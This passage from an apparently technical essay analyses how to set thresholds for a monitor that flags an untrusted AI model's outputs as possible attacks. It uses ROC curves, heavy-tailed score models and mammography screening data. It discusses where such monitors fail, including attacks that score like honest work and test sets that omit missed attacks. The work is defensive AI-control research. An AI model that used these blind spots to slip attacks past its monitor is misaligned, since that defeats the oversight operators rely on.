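| Harm of one attack, in perfectly done tasks | Target slope | Threshold | FPR | Safety | Usefulness |
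|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1.73 | 4.2% | 89.8% | 0.892 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 16.8% | 97.9% | 0.866 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 42.2% | 99.7% | 0.816 |

Each tenfold increase in harm lowers the threshold by the same amount, 0.77 when *d* is 3. Each step sends more additional honest work to the trusted model than the one before, because the threshold moves toward the middle of the honest distribution, where honest outputs are densest.

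The rarity of attacks raises the threshold, and the harm they do lowers it. Landy describes the same conflict for airport baggage screeners, who almost never see a bomb but must not miss one. In this example, rarity raises the threshold by 2.30 from the midpoint of 1.5. An attack as harmful as losing 100 tasks lowers it by 2.07, and one as harmful as losing 10,000 tasks lowers it by 3.61.

Landy reports that observers in detection experiments with lopsided rewards or base rates typically move their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. Operators who set a threshold by looking at a few flagged examples could make the same mistake, so they should at least do the calculation.

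De Paula and colleagues show more generally that a steep likelihood ratio keeps the best threshold close to the point where the slope is 1. Here the logarithm of the ratio rises by *d* per unit of score, so the adjustment for costs and rarity is inversely proportional to *d*. With the same two levels of harm, the best false positive rates are 4.2% and 42% at *d* = 3, but 1.5% and 15% at *d* = 4. At *d* = 1 and the higher harm, the best threshold defers on more than 99.9% of honest outputs, so the operators would lose little by switching the monitor off and using the trusted model for everything.

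Ignoring costs and setting the threshold where the slope is 1 adds little to the expected loss at the lower stakes. With *d* = 3 and a harm of 100, the best threshold reduces the expected loss by only 7% compared with that point, but with a harm of 10,000 it reduces the loss by 84%. When de Paula and colleagues compared the two kinds of cutoff on SARS-CoV-2 antibody tests, taking costs and prevalence into account reduced the estimated loss by up to 63%.

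A monitor can rank outputs very well and still not be worth using. Al Labadi and colleagues construct a diagnostic test with an AUC of 0.99 for a disease that affects 1 person in 100. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best policy is to declare everybody healthy. The likelihood ratio in their example never exceeds 99, and the target slope is also 99, so no score justifies a positive result. With equal-spread bell curves, the ratio has no upper limit and some finite threshold is always worth using, but that threshold may catch few attacks. If a missed attack were no worse than a false positive, the *d* = 3 monitor would stop only 21% of attacks.

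### Past the knee, the lowest-scoring attacks decide the cost

At a harm of 10,000, the operators are well past the knee. Compared with the best threshold for a harm of 100, they replace an additional 38% of honest work to stop an additional 10% of attacks. The change is still worthwhile because it lowers the expected loss from the equivalent of 1.03 tasks per output to 0.11.

Operators would lose 0.20 by deferring to the trusted model on everything, so even with a monitor whose AUC is 0.98, they avoid less than half of that loss. They can't reach 100% safety without deferring on everything, because normally distributed attack scores have no minimum.

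The new threshold is barely above the average honest score and 2.8 standard deviations below the average attack score. Under the bell-curve model, about 1 in 400 attacks score below it, so a test set of 100 attacks has only a 22% chance of containing any. The operators would therefore be relying on the shape of the bell curve where they probably have no data.

A slightly different distribution shape would change the results at high false positive rates. The logistic distribution looks much like the normal one but has somewhat fatter tails, and Swets says that only exceptionally reliable data could distinguish the ROC curves they produce. A logistic curve that matches the *d* = 3 curve where the slope is 1 gives 89.5% safety at a false positive rate of 4.2%, almost the same as the 89.8% in the table. At 42.2%, it gives 99.3% instead of 99.7%, so nearly three times as many attacks get through.

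A few attacks that the monitor can't recognize would do similar damage. Suppose 1% of attacks have the same score distribution as honest work, while the rest follow the *d* = 3 model. At the threshold for a harm of 100, the share of attacks that get through rises from 10.2% to 11.1%, which the operators might never notice. At the threshold for a harm of 10,000, it rises from 0.25% to 0.83%. Choosing a new threshold helps only slightly. The best one now replaces 51% of honest work, and the monitor's advantage over deferring on everything falls from 0.09 tasks per output to 0.04.

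## Heavy-tailed honest scores: why the curve flattens

When some honest outputs look like attacks, the operators have to defer on many honest outputs to gain even the first few points of safety, because those outputs score as high as the attacks. Attacks that look like honest work have this effect on the last few points instead. The easiest way to model honest outputs that look like attacks is to keep the two bell curves and widen the honest one.

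### Honest scores that spread more widely

Honest work covers every kind of task that people bring to a model, while the attacks in a test set may come from only a few methods, so it wouldn't be surprising if honest scores varied more. The results of the five-level monitor already pointed that way. Suppose that honest scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and attack scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 1. *On the Binormal Predictive Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* gives the ROC curve for any two bell curves as

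$$R(\alpha) = \Phi\{a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\}, \qquad a = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_1}, \qquad b = \frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1},$$

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of honest scores, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those of attack scores. Here *a* is 3 and *b* is 2. A 1% false positive rate now requires a threshold of 4.65. That is 1.65 standard deviations above the average attack, so only 4.9% of attacks score above it. When both spreads were 1, the figure was 75%.

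The AUC is still fairly high, at 0.91. Li and Yu use an example with the opposite arrangement, where the positive scores have three times the spread of the negative ones and an average only 1 higher. The AUC there is just 0.62, but at a 1% false positive rate the formula gives 33% safety, almost seven times as much as for the monitor with wide honest scores.

When honest scores are widely spread, a monitor with a very strict threshold does worse than random deferral because it flags a larger share of honest outputs than of attacks. Here, this happens at thresholds above 6. At a threshold of 6, the false positive rate is 0.135% and the curve crosses the diagonal, where *a* + *b*Φ⁻¹(α) = Φ⁻¹(α).

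The likelihood ratio explains the dip. At score *s* it is

$$\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} = 2\exp\left\{-\frac{(s-3)^2}{2} + \frac{s^2}{8}\right\}.$$

The ratio of attack density to honest density rises to a peak of 9.0 at a score of 4 and then falls. It drops below 1 at a score of 6.42, and a score of 8 is 45 times as common among honest outputs as among attacks. A threshold flags the highest scores first, so it starts with the outputs that are least likely to be attacks.

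The operators can repair the dip, like the swapped levels of the five-level monitor, by ranking outputs by likelihood ratio. They flag scores close to 4 first, then widen the band in both directions. Each step adds the outputs with the highest remaining ratio, so the slope of the curve never rises. Sacchetto and Gasparini (2018) prove in *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems* that this ranking always gives a concave curve, whether or not the ratio rises with the original score.

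| FPR | Safety, highest scores flagged first | Safety, highest likelihood ratios flagged first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 8.9% |
| 5% | 38.6% | 40.8% |
| 10% | 66.9% | 67.5% |

The repair removes the dip but leaves the curve flat. The ratio never exceeds 9.0, so no rule based on this score can stop more than 9% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. The repair also requires operators to release the outputs with the highest scores, because a fitted bell curve predicts few attacks there. Operators could instead keep flagging everything above 6.42, which would replace less than 0.07% of honest work.

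It is doubtful that such dips are real. Sacchetto and Gasparini combined three blood measurements into a prostate cancer score for 58 patients with cancer and 170 without. The fitted spread was twice as large among patients without cancer, as in the example above. With their fitted values, the curve lies below the diagonal at every false positive rate under about 4.6%, but only about eight of the 170 patients fall in that region. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, a paper on simulating radiologists' ratings, cites a finding that such "hooks" do not appear when analysts fit curves to reliable data. A dip in a fitted curve may therefore come from the bell-curve assumption. By contrast, a test set of reasonable size can directly confirm low safety at a 1% or 5% false positive rate.

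### When 5% of honest outputs score like attacks

Honest and attack scores can overlap at the top of the ranking because honest scores are widely spread, or because a small group of tasks is unusual. For example, a user may legitimately ask for a program that deletes backups or opens network connections, and honest work on that task could look much like sabotage. Suppose 5% of honest outputs have the same score distribution as attacks, N(3, 1), and the other 95% follow N(0, 1).

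The AUC barely changes. A random attack outscores an ordinary honest output 98.3% of the time and an attack-like one half the time, so

$$\mathrm{AUC} = 0.95 \times 0.983 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.959.$$

Without the attack-like group it was 0.983. But adding the group lowers safety from 75% to 20% at a 1% false positive rate, from 91% to 77% at 5%, and from 96% to 92% at 10%.

The reason is simple counting. Any threshold that catches a share *R* of attacks also flags the same share of the attack-like honest outputs. These make up 5% of honest work, so the false positive rate is at least 0.05*R*, whatever the other honest scores look like. Therefore

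$$\alpha \ge 0.05\,R, \qquad \text{or} \qquad R \le \frac{\alpha}{0.05}.$$

At a 1% false positive rate, the limit on safety is 20%, and the monitor reaches 19.9%. Even if the monitor perfectly separated the other 95% of honest outputs from attacks, safety would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. Once the false positive rate reaches 5%, the limit is 100% and no longer restricts safety.

The full curve is easy to calculate from the old one. If the false positive rate on ordinary outputs is α₀, the overall rate is 0.95α₀ + 0.05*R*, which gives the following costs for each level of safety:

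| Safety | FPR without attack-like honest outputs | FPR when 5% of honest outputs score like attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.006% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 0.13% | 2.6% |
| 75% | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| 99% | 25.0% | 28.7% |

Heavy tails make little difference to operators who want 99% safety, since they were already replacing a quarter of honest work. But operators who want to stop half of all attacks must replace about twenty times as much honest work as before. The curve starts as an almost straight line with a slope of 20 and bends only once most attacks are above the threshold.

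This can also make it best never to defer. With equal-spread bell curves, some score was always high enough to justify deferral. Now the likelihood ratio can't exceed 20, so no score justifies deferral if the target slope is higher than that. With one attack in 1,000 outputs and a quality gap of 0.2, this happens when an attack does less harm than losing about 10 perfectly done tasks. When an attack does as much harm as losing 100 such tasks, the best threshold hardly moves and safety stays at about 89%, but the false positive rate doubles from 4.2% to 8.3%.

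Conversely, if the likelihood ratio of a score never exceeds *M*, its honest distribution is the same as one in which a share 1/*M* of honest outputs have the same score distribution as attacks. For the wide bell curve, *M* is 9.0, so that monitor is equivalent to one with an attack-like group of about 11%. Operators who see only the scores couldn't tell which explanation is right.

### Three kinds of tail under the same shift

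So far the honest scores have differed in shape from the attack scores. The curve can also flatten when both have the same shape and attacks score *d* higher, if that shape has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. At strict thresholds, the key quantity is the ratio *R*/α, which is the number of attacks the monitor stops divided by the number random deferral would stop at the same false positive rate.

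For bell curves with a spread of 1, the share of scores above a high threshold *t* is approximately the density at *t* divided by *t*. This gives

$$\frac{R}{\alpha} \approx \frac{t}{t-d}\,e^{\,dt - d^2/2},$$

which grows without limit as the threshold rises. The stricter the operators are, the better the monitor does relative to chance.

With exponential tails, the share of honest scores above *t* is proportional to *e*⁻ᵗ, and the share of attack scores above *t* is proportional to *e*⁻⁽ᵗ⁻ᵈ⁾. The ratio of the attack share to the honest share is therefore *e*ᵈ at every threshold in the tail. If *d* is 3, the monitor stops 20.1 times as many attacks as random deferral, and raising the threshold further doesn't increase that multiple.

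With power-law tails, the share above *t* is roughly proportional to *t*⁻ᵛ for some exponent ν, so

$$\frac{R}{\alpha} \approx \left(1 - \frac{d}{t}\right)^{-\nu} \to 1.$$

If attack scores are shifted 3 points above honest scores, the shift helps the monitor tell them apart at a threshold of 7. But at a threshold of 70, almost as many honest outputs as attacks score above the threshold, and the monitor does little better than chance.

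The table compares the three cases with a shift of 3. The exponential case uses a two-sided exponential distribution with rate 1, and the power-law case uses Student's *t* distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has power-law tails with ν = 2.

| FPR | Safety, bell curves | Safety, exponential tails | Safety, power-law tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.7% | 87.6% | 80.9% |
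| 5% | 91.2% | 75.1% | 52.8% |
| 1% | 75.0% | 20.1% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 46.4% | 2.0% | 0.13% |
| 0.01% | 23.6% | 0.2% | 0.011% |

At a 10% false positive rate, all three monitors stop more than 80% of attacks, so an operator might consider them similar. At 0.1%, the first stops about 350 times as many as the third. Unless operators know the shape of the tails, they can therefore infer very little about performance at strict thresholds from results at moderate ones.

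An operator can't determine the cause of a curve's shape from the curve alone. At a 1% false positive rate, safety in the exponential column is almost the same as for the monitor with 5% attack-like honest outputs, and both curves have a maximum slope of 20. An operator who saw either curve might look for a group of unusual tasks that doesn't exist, or overlook one that does.

The ratio also tends to 1 for a wider class than power laws, called subexponential distributions. *Extreme proxies for causal identification* (Bodik and Thams, 2026) describes this class, in which adding a fixed amount to a high threshold barely changes the share of values above it. The class includes the lognormal distribution, whose tail is lighter than any power law. The paper also mentions that in this class a very large sum usually comes from one exceptionally large term rather than several moderately large ones.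 If a monitor adds up the suspicion from every step of a long task, a very high total might therefore come from one odd but harmless step.

Ranking outputs by likelihood ratio would also help the power-law monitor. The ratio peaks at 16 when the score is 3.56 and then falls back toward 1, so flagging outputs that score in a band around 3.56 raises safety at a 1% false positive rate from 2.9% to about 16%. But the band depends on exactly where the test attacks scored, and the operators would release every output that scored well above it.

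### Only the comparison between the two tails matters

Compressing the scores keeps them in the same order, so it leaves the ROC curve unchanged. The heavy tail of the honest scores is therefore not in itself the problem.

Operators can therefore give the honest tail any shape they like. They could replace every score with the percentage of honest outputs that score lower. Honest scores would then be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with no tail, and the ROC curve would be the same. In the power-law example, attack scores would bunch below 100, with still only 2.9% of them in the top percentile.

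A heavy honest tail is also harmless if the attack tail is heavy enough. Suppose that the share of honest scores above *y* is *y*⁻² and the share of attack scores above *y* is *y*⁻⁰·⁵, for all *y* above 1. The honest scores have infinite variance, but the curve is

$$R(\alpha) = \alpha^{1/4}.$$

This gives 32% safety at a 1% false positive rate and 10% at 0.01%. The second figure is a thousand times better than chance. Li and Yu point out that taking logs of the scores would turn both power laws into exponential distributions and give the same curve.

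The curve flattened in the three-tail comparison because a fixed shift became negligible compared with the scores. If attacks had multiplied the scores by some factor, the ratio *R*/α would have settled above 1. Giannitrapani and Frezza (2026) derive a similar limit in *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective*, a paper on training neural networks one layer at a time. They compare two groups of signals that follow Student's *t* distributions and differ only in scale. If one group's scale is *r* times the other's, the likelihood ratio for an extreme signal never exceeds *r*ᵛ, where *v* is the number of degrees of freedom. In their example *r* is 1.10, so with 3 degrees of freedom even an enormous signal is only 1.33 times as common in the larger-scale group as in the other.

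The curve is enough for this comparison. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (2022) proves that the best possible ROC curve determines how the likelihood ratio is distributed in each of the two groups, and that either distribution determines the curve. Neither the curve nor the ratio depends on the units in which a monitor reports its scores.

### An index for the start of the curve

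Li and Yu measure the relative weight of the two tails with an index, γ. Near the left edge of many ROC curves,

$$R(\alpha) = \alpha^{\gamma}\,\ell(\alpha),$$

where ℓ is a *slowly varying* factor, which means that ℓ(*c*α)/ℓ(α) tends to 1 for any fixed *c* as α goes to 0. A constant is slowly varying, and so is a logarithm. Mathematicians say that such a curve *varies regularly* at zero. If the operators make the false positive rate ten times smaller, safety eventually becomes about 10^γ times smaller.

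When γ is less than 1, attack scores have the heavier tail and the advantage over random deferral grows as the threshold rises. When γ is greater than 1, honest scores have the heavier tail, so the advantage disappears and the curve eventually falls below the diagonal. For power-law tails, γ is the attack exponent divided by the honest exponent, which was 0.5/2 in the last example. For bell curves, γ is *b*², where *b* is the honest spread divided by the attack spread.

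If γ equals 1, the two tails are comparable except for the slowly varying factor, which can still make an enormous difference. All three monitors in the same-shift comparison have γ = 1, but the factor grows without limit for bell curves (though more slowly than any power of 1/α), is 20.1 for exponential tails, and tends to 1 for power-law tails. Operators therefore can't tell from γ alone which of the three they have.

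An estimate at realistic false positive rates is more informative. Li and Yu estimate γ from two points on the measured curve:

$$\hat\gamma = \frac{\ln R(\alpha) - \ln R(\alpha/2)}{\ln 2}.$$

Applied to the exact curves at 1% and 0.5%, the formula gives the values in the last column below.

| Scores | γ in the limit | Limit of *R*/α | Estimate of γ at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curves, equal spread, shift 3 | 1 | No limit | 0.17 |
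| 5% of honest outputs score like attacks | 1 | 20 | 0.99 |
| Exponential tails, shift 3 | 1 | 20.1 | 1.00 |
| Power-law tails, shift 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.52 |
| Bell curves, honest spread doubled | 4 | 0 | 1.65 |

If the estimate is 0.17, halving the false positive rate reduces safety by only about a ninth. If it is 1, safety also halves, and above 1 the operators lose safety faster than they regain usefulness. An estimate near or above 1 is therefore a warning sign that the operators have moved left of the knee.

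The estimate needs a lot of data. With 1,000 honest outputs and 100 attacks, the point on the curve at a 0.5% false positive rate depends on five honest outputs and, in the power-law example, about one attack. Li and Yu had the same problem in their educational experiment, which compared 3,936 students who could win lottery tickets for finishing lessons with 1,961 who couldn't. More treated students than expected exceeded the study-time cutoff for the top 5% of untreated students, but at the cutoff for the top 1%, the confidence interval for the excess included zero.

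### Why logs don't help and new information can

In the power-law example, a 0.1% false positive rate requires a threshold of 22.3. Taking logs of the positive scores changes the threshold to 3.1 and makes a plot of the high scores much easier to read. The same honest outputs and the same 0.13% of attacks still score above the threshold.

Taking logs of the scores can still help to estimate a threshold. *Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, 2026) considers the opposite end of the curve, where the allowed miss rate is below 1/n, with n the number of positive training examples. The threshold then has to lie beyond the most extreme positive example observed. The paper assumes a light tail, because a heavy one might require a safety margin so large that the classifier would call everything positive. Taking logs could turn a power-law tail into one that the paper's method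 can handle. But the correct threshold would still divide the outputs in the same way, so operators would estimate the trade-off better without improving it.

When a monitor adds up several scores, taking the log of each score first can change how the totals rank, while taking the log of the total can't. Giannitrapani and Frezza tested the best such transformation of individual signals, which limits how much any one signal can contribute to the total, on simulated data with 64 heavy-tailed signals per case. Compared with adding the raw signals, it raised the AUC by 0.195 with 3 degrees of freedom and by 0.099 with 5, but made no difference with 50, where the tails are nearly normal. On real trained networks, the version they tested changed the AUC by at most about 0.02 compared with a simpler statistic, because the two groups differed more in structure than in scale. Limiting the influence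 of single steps is therefore worth trying when a monitor adds up many scores, but it won't always help.

New information can change how outputs are ranked even when there is only one score. Suppose the 5% of honest outputs that score like attacks on the earlier monitor all come from one recognizable type of task, such as security testing. The operators can identify the type from the user's request and set a separate threshold for it. If they never defer on security tasks and use their whole 1% false-positive allowance on the other 95% of tasks, they stop 76% of the attacks there. If attacks are spread evenly over all tasks, overall safety is 72%, compared with 20% for a single threshold.

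Even with this improvement, the score can't distinguish attacks from honest work on security tasks, and every attack on those tasks now goes through. If half of all attacks were on security tasks, overall safety would be 38%. The operators could use the trusted model for every security task, but this would add 5 percentage points to the false positive rate. To do better, they would need information that separates attacks from honest work on these tasks, perhaps from a second, more careful look at the flagged outputs.

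Giannitrapani and Frezza suggest another kind of information, a reference value for each case. In their setting, a large signal may mean that an image is distorted or just that it contains a lot of detail, and one number measured on the clean version would help distinguish the two. They leave the experiment for future work, but the possible gain for a suspicion score is easy to calculate. Suppose honest scores vary partly because some tasks look more dangerous than others, with a variance of 3, and partly because the monitor's readings are noisy, with a variance of 1. An attack adds 3 to the score honest work on the same task would have received. The standard deviation of honest scores is 2, so *d* is only 1.5 and safety at a 1% false positive rate is 20%.

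If the operators know the typical honest score for each task and subtract it, only the noise remains, so *d* is 3 and safety is 75%. Subtraction helps where taking logs doesn't because the amount subtracted differs from task to task, which can change how outputs rank. An output with a raw score of 5 can end up below one with a raw score of 3. Even if the reference values have errors as large as the monitor's own noise, *d* is still 2.1 and safety is 42%.

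## Mammography triage: one score, two kinds of cancer

In breast cancer screening, a single score can produce both a sharp knee and a flat curve. Most European programs have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray), although radiologists are scarce and more than 99% of the women have no cancer. An AI system can score each examination for signs of cancer, and a threshold on that score can determine which examinations get more of the radiologists' time. Cancers correspond to attacks, and cancer-free examinations to honest outputs.

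Researchers count two kinds of cancer separately. Radiologists find *screen-detected cancers* by calling a woman back after her mammogram. *Interval cancers* are found after a negative screening and before the next one is due. The same system scores both kinds, and both are compared with the same healthy examinations, so any difference between the two ROC curves must come from the cancers.

The ROC curves from mammography apply to deferral, but the usefulness axis doesn't, because a flagged mammogram goes to more readers, whereas a flagged output goes to a weaker model. A false positive in screening takes up a radiologist's time but doesn't lower the quality of the work. And flagging a cancer helps only if a reader then recognizes it.

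### A million Norwegian examinations

In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial system called Vara on examinations performed at ten Norwegian breast centers between 2004 and 2021. Radiologists had already read all the examinations without Vara, so its scores could not affect which cancers they found. There were 5,977 screen-detected cancers and 1,812 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed within two years of the screening.

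The study gives the share of each kind of cancer that falls among the highest-scoring 1%, 2%, 3% and 10% of all examinations. Those four percentages include examinations with cancer, so they are slightly higher than the false positive rates. For example, the top 1% is 10,172 examinations, of which 3,942 were cancers. The other 6,230 are 0.6% of the 1,009,419 cancer-free examinations.

| Examinations flagged | FPR | Screen-detected cancers flagged | Interval cancers flagged | All cancers flagged |
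|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.6% | 63.5% | 8.1% | 50.6% |
| Top 2% | 1.5% | 76.1% | 14.6% | 61.8% |
| Top 3% | 2.5% | 81.5% | 19.0% | 67.0% |
| Top 10% | 9.5% | 92.8% | 38.2% | 80.1% |

Joining these points with straight lines gives the slope of each curve, which is the average likelihood ratio over that range of scores:

| Range of FPR | Slope, screen-detected | Slope, interval | Slope, all cancers |
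|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.6% | 103 | 13 | 82 |
| 0.6% to 1.5% | 14 | 7.1 | 12 |
| 1.5% to 2.5% | 5.6 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 2.5% to 9.5% | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 9.5% to 100% | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

The curve for screen-detected cancers has a sharp knee, where its slope falls from 103 to less than 2 while the false positive rate rises by only a few percentage points. The curve for interval cancers starts with a slope of 13 and bends slowly. It is the steeper of the two past a false positive rate of 2.5%, because the threshold has already caught most of the screen-detected cancers but relatively few of the interval cancers.

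Vara also produces a score for clearing normal examinations, and Hovda and colleagues report its results at looser thresholds. On that score, the slope for interval cancers falls below 1 only after about 30% of cancer-free examinations have been flagged. Flagging half of all examinations catches 81% of interval cancers, while flagging the top 3% catches the same share of screen-detected cancers, with a false positive rate about 20 times lower.

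The equal-spread bell-curve model fits both curves well. The four thresholds in the table give values of *d* between 2.77 and 2.87 for screen-detected cancers, and between 1.01 and 1.11 for interval cancers. In effect, the same system is a monitor with *d* close to 3 for screen-detected cancers and close to 1 for interval cancers.

The interval curve is flat because many interval cancers look like ordinary healthy examinations, not because the healthy examinations have a heavy tail. At the strictest threshold, the system caught 63.5% of screen-detected cancers at a false positive rate of 0.6%, so by the earlier counting argument, less than 1% of healthy examinations can score like those cancers.

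### How pooling hides the difference

Hovda and colleagues report an AUC of 0.922 for all cancers together. Screen-detected cancers make up 76.7% of the total, so at any false positive rate the pooled curve is a weighted average:

$$R(\alpha) = 0.767\,R_{\text{screen}}(\alpha) + 0.233\,R_{\text{interval}}(\alpha).$$

The areas under the curves average in the same way. The AUC for screen-detected cancers alone is 0.974, so the AUC for interval cancers must be about

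$$\frac{0.922 - 0.767 \times 0.974}{0.233} \approx 0.75.$$

An AUC of 0.92 could also come from a single kind of cancer with *d* = 2. A score with that curve would catch only 31% of cancers at a false positive rate of 0.6%, while the system caught 51%. At a false positive rate of 50% it would miss 2.3%, while the system's other score missed 4.7%. The mixture does better than the single bell curve at strict thresholds because most of its cancers are easy to detect. It does worse at loose thresholds because the cancers still missed are mostly hard to detect.

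Interval cancers, the hard kind, are 23% of all cancers but less than 4% of those in the top 1% of scores, so testing only strict thresholds reveals very little about them. When the share of examinations flagged by the looser score rises from 10% to 50%, about two thirds of the additional cancers flagged are interval cancers.

The mix of cancers can reverse a comparison. At center 4 of the ten, the AUC was 0.982 for screen-detected cancers and 0.924 for all cancers. At center 5 the figures were 0.980 and 0.933. Solving for interval cancers as before gives about 0.79 at center 4 and 0.71 at center 5. The system therefore did better at center 4 on each kind of cancer but worse on the two combined, because interval cancers were 29% of the total there and 18% at center 5. Center 5 had 50 interval cancers and the confidence intervals overlapped, so this isn't evidence of a real difference between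 the centers. But two monitors tested on different mixes of attacks could be ranked in the wrong order for the same reason.

If half of the Norwegian cancers had been interval cancers, with the same system and the same healthy examinations, the pooled AUC would have been 0.86, and the share of cancers caught at a false positive rate of 2.5% would have fallen from 67% to 50%.

A screening program can expect next year's mix of cancers to resemble this year's, because tumors don't adapt to the scoring. Operators of an untrusted model can't assume that its attacks will match the mix in their test set. The people who build the test set decide that mix, and the model's real attacks could be mostly of the hard kind. If attacks came in two kinds with the two curves above, and the quality gap were 0.3, a false positive rate of 2.5% would reduce usefulness by 0.0075, and safety could be anything from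 19% to 81.5%, depending on the mix. Operators should therefore draw a separate curve for each kind of attack they can distinguish, and calculate safety for several mixes.

### What the labels mean

Treating the two kinds of cancer as easy and hard has a problem. Screen-detected cancers are by definition ones that radiologists could see. Interval cancers include ones that radiologists overlooked, but also tumors too faint to justify a recall and tumors that had not yet appeared. No reading of the mammogram could have found this last group, although a woman's score might still be high because her general risk was high.

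Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, tried to separate these groups. Two experienced radiologists reviewed the last screening mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers, and the commercial AI system Transpara scored the same images from 1 to 10.

| Radiologists' verdict on the earlier mammogram | Women | Share | Median AI score |
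|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer not visible | 260 | 60.6% | 6.7 |
| Minimal signs | 113 | 26.3% | 9.0 |
| Missed or misinterpreted | 56 | 13.1% | 9.7 |

The system is calibrated so that about a tenth of screening examinations score 10. Of the cancers the radiologists could see in retrospect, 57% scored 10, compared with 18% of those they couldn't see. Much of the flatness of the interval curve therefore comes from cancers that left little or no trace on the image.

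Visibility doesn't explain the whole difference. At a stricter threshold that would flag about 1% of examinations, Transpara caught 12% of the visible interval cancers, while Vara caught 63.5% of screen-detected cancers in its top 1%. These figures come from different systems and countries, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but interval cancers that were visible in retrospect still seem to have been much harder to recognize than the ones radiologists caught.

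Other reviews also find many "true" interval cancers, meaning ones that were invisible at screening. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers in population mammography screening* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) cites reviews from Wales and Italy that classified 58% and 55% of interval cancers as true. A smaller review, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, looked at 46 interval cancers after screening with a layered form of mammography and classified 41% as true.

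These verdicts depend on the reviewers. Lång and colleagues point out that their radiologists knew every woman had developed cancer, which could have led them to classify too many cancers as missed. Reviewers could also classify too few as missed. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* examined 120 Norwegian interval cancers with an AI score of 10. The system had marked the right place in 93 of them, and in 37 of those the reviewers saw nothing suspicious on the screening image. The system may have detected signs that people couldn't see. Some of the matches could also be luck, because only 21% of the correct markings matched in both X-ray views when reviewers saw nothing or only non-specific signs, compared with 48% when the signs were clearer.

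The time between screenings matters as well as the tumor's visibility. AuntMinnieEurope's *Mirai shows promise for detecting interval breast cancers* describes a British test of Mirai, a model that predicts future cancer risk from a mammogram. The top 1% of scores included 3.6% of interval cancers and the top 10% included 26.1%, an even flatter curve than Vara's. According to the Radiological Society of North America, the data came from 134,217 women in a program that screens every three years, so tumors had an extra year to appear after the mammogram. Mirai also has a different purpose from Vara, which may account for some of the difference.

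A test set of attacks can have the same bias as the screen-detected group. If operators collect only attacks that an earlier monitor or a human reviewer caught, they leave out the ones those detectors missed. The curve for a new monitor that relies on similar clues will appear to have a sharp knee. Adding attacks discovered in other ways, such as through the damage they did, would give a more realistic curve.

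Even the easy group includes some cancers that are hard for a machine. Vara's score for clearing normal examinations put 107 screen-detected cancers among the lowest 70% of examinations. Both radiologists had independently rated 12 of these at least 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion. Hovda and colleagues think the system should most likely have scored those 12 higher.

### A randomized trial of triage

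Test data can show which cancers a threshold would flag, but not what radiologists would do next. Of the 344 interval cancers in Vara's top 3%, both radiologists had originally rated 226 as negative. A flag might have prompted them to look again, or they might have dismissed it, and only a trial with real patients can show which.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the final results of such a trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women either to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. An earlier report by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describes the procedure in detail. In the AI group, Transpara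 scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and for scores of 8 or more the system also marked suspicious areas on the image.

In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2023) tested the same version of Transpara on older Norwegian mammograms, so their results indicate which cancers this cut-off sends to two readers. They used controls without cancer, so the false positive rate needs no conversion.

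| Scores flagged | FPR | Screen-detected cancers flagged | Interval cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 only | 9.1% | 92.7% | 40.0% |
| 9 and 10 | 18.3% | 95.7% | 58.0% |
| 8 to 10 | 26.7% | 97.3% | 64.3% |

These figures are close to Vara's at its 10% threshold. If scores within each level count as ties, the AUC for interval cancers is 0.74, also close to the estimate for Vara. Lowering the cut-off from 10 to 9 would double the false positive rate to catch another 3% of screen-detected cancers and another 18% of interval cancers. Whether that is worthwhile depends almost entirely on how much the program values finding interval cancers. These tend to be more aggressive, which is an argument for a lower cut-off than one chosen from the pooled curve.

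In the trial, 7.2% of examinations in the AI group scored 10, less than the tenth that the calibration was meant to produce. The same threshold can flag a different share of cases in a new population, so operators who set one on test data should check what share it flags in use.

The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the control group's 109,692. The main question was whether fewer readings would lead to more missed cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval is just below that limit.

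The trial therefore gives good evidence that triage didn't make screening much worse, but it doesn't show that AI prevents interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute reduction in interval cancers as 0.21 per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.70, so the true effect could be zero or a small increase.

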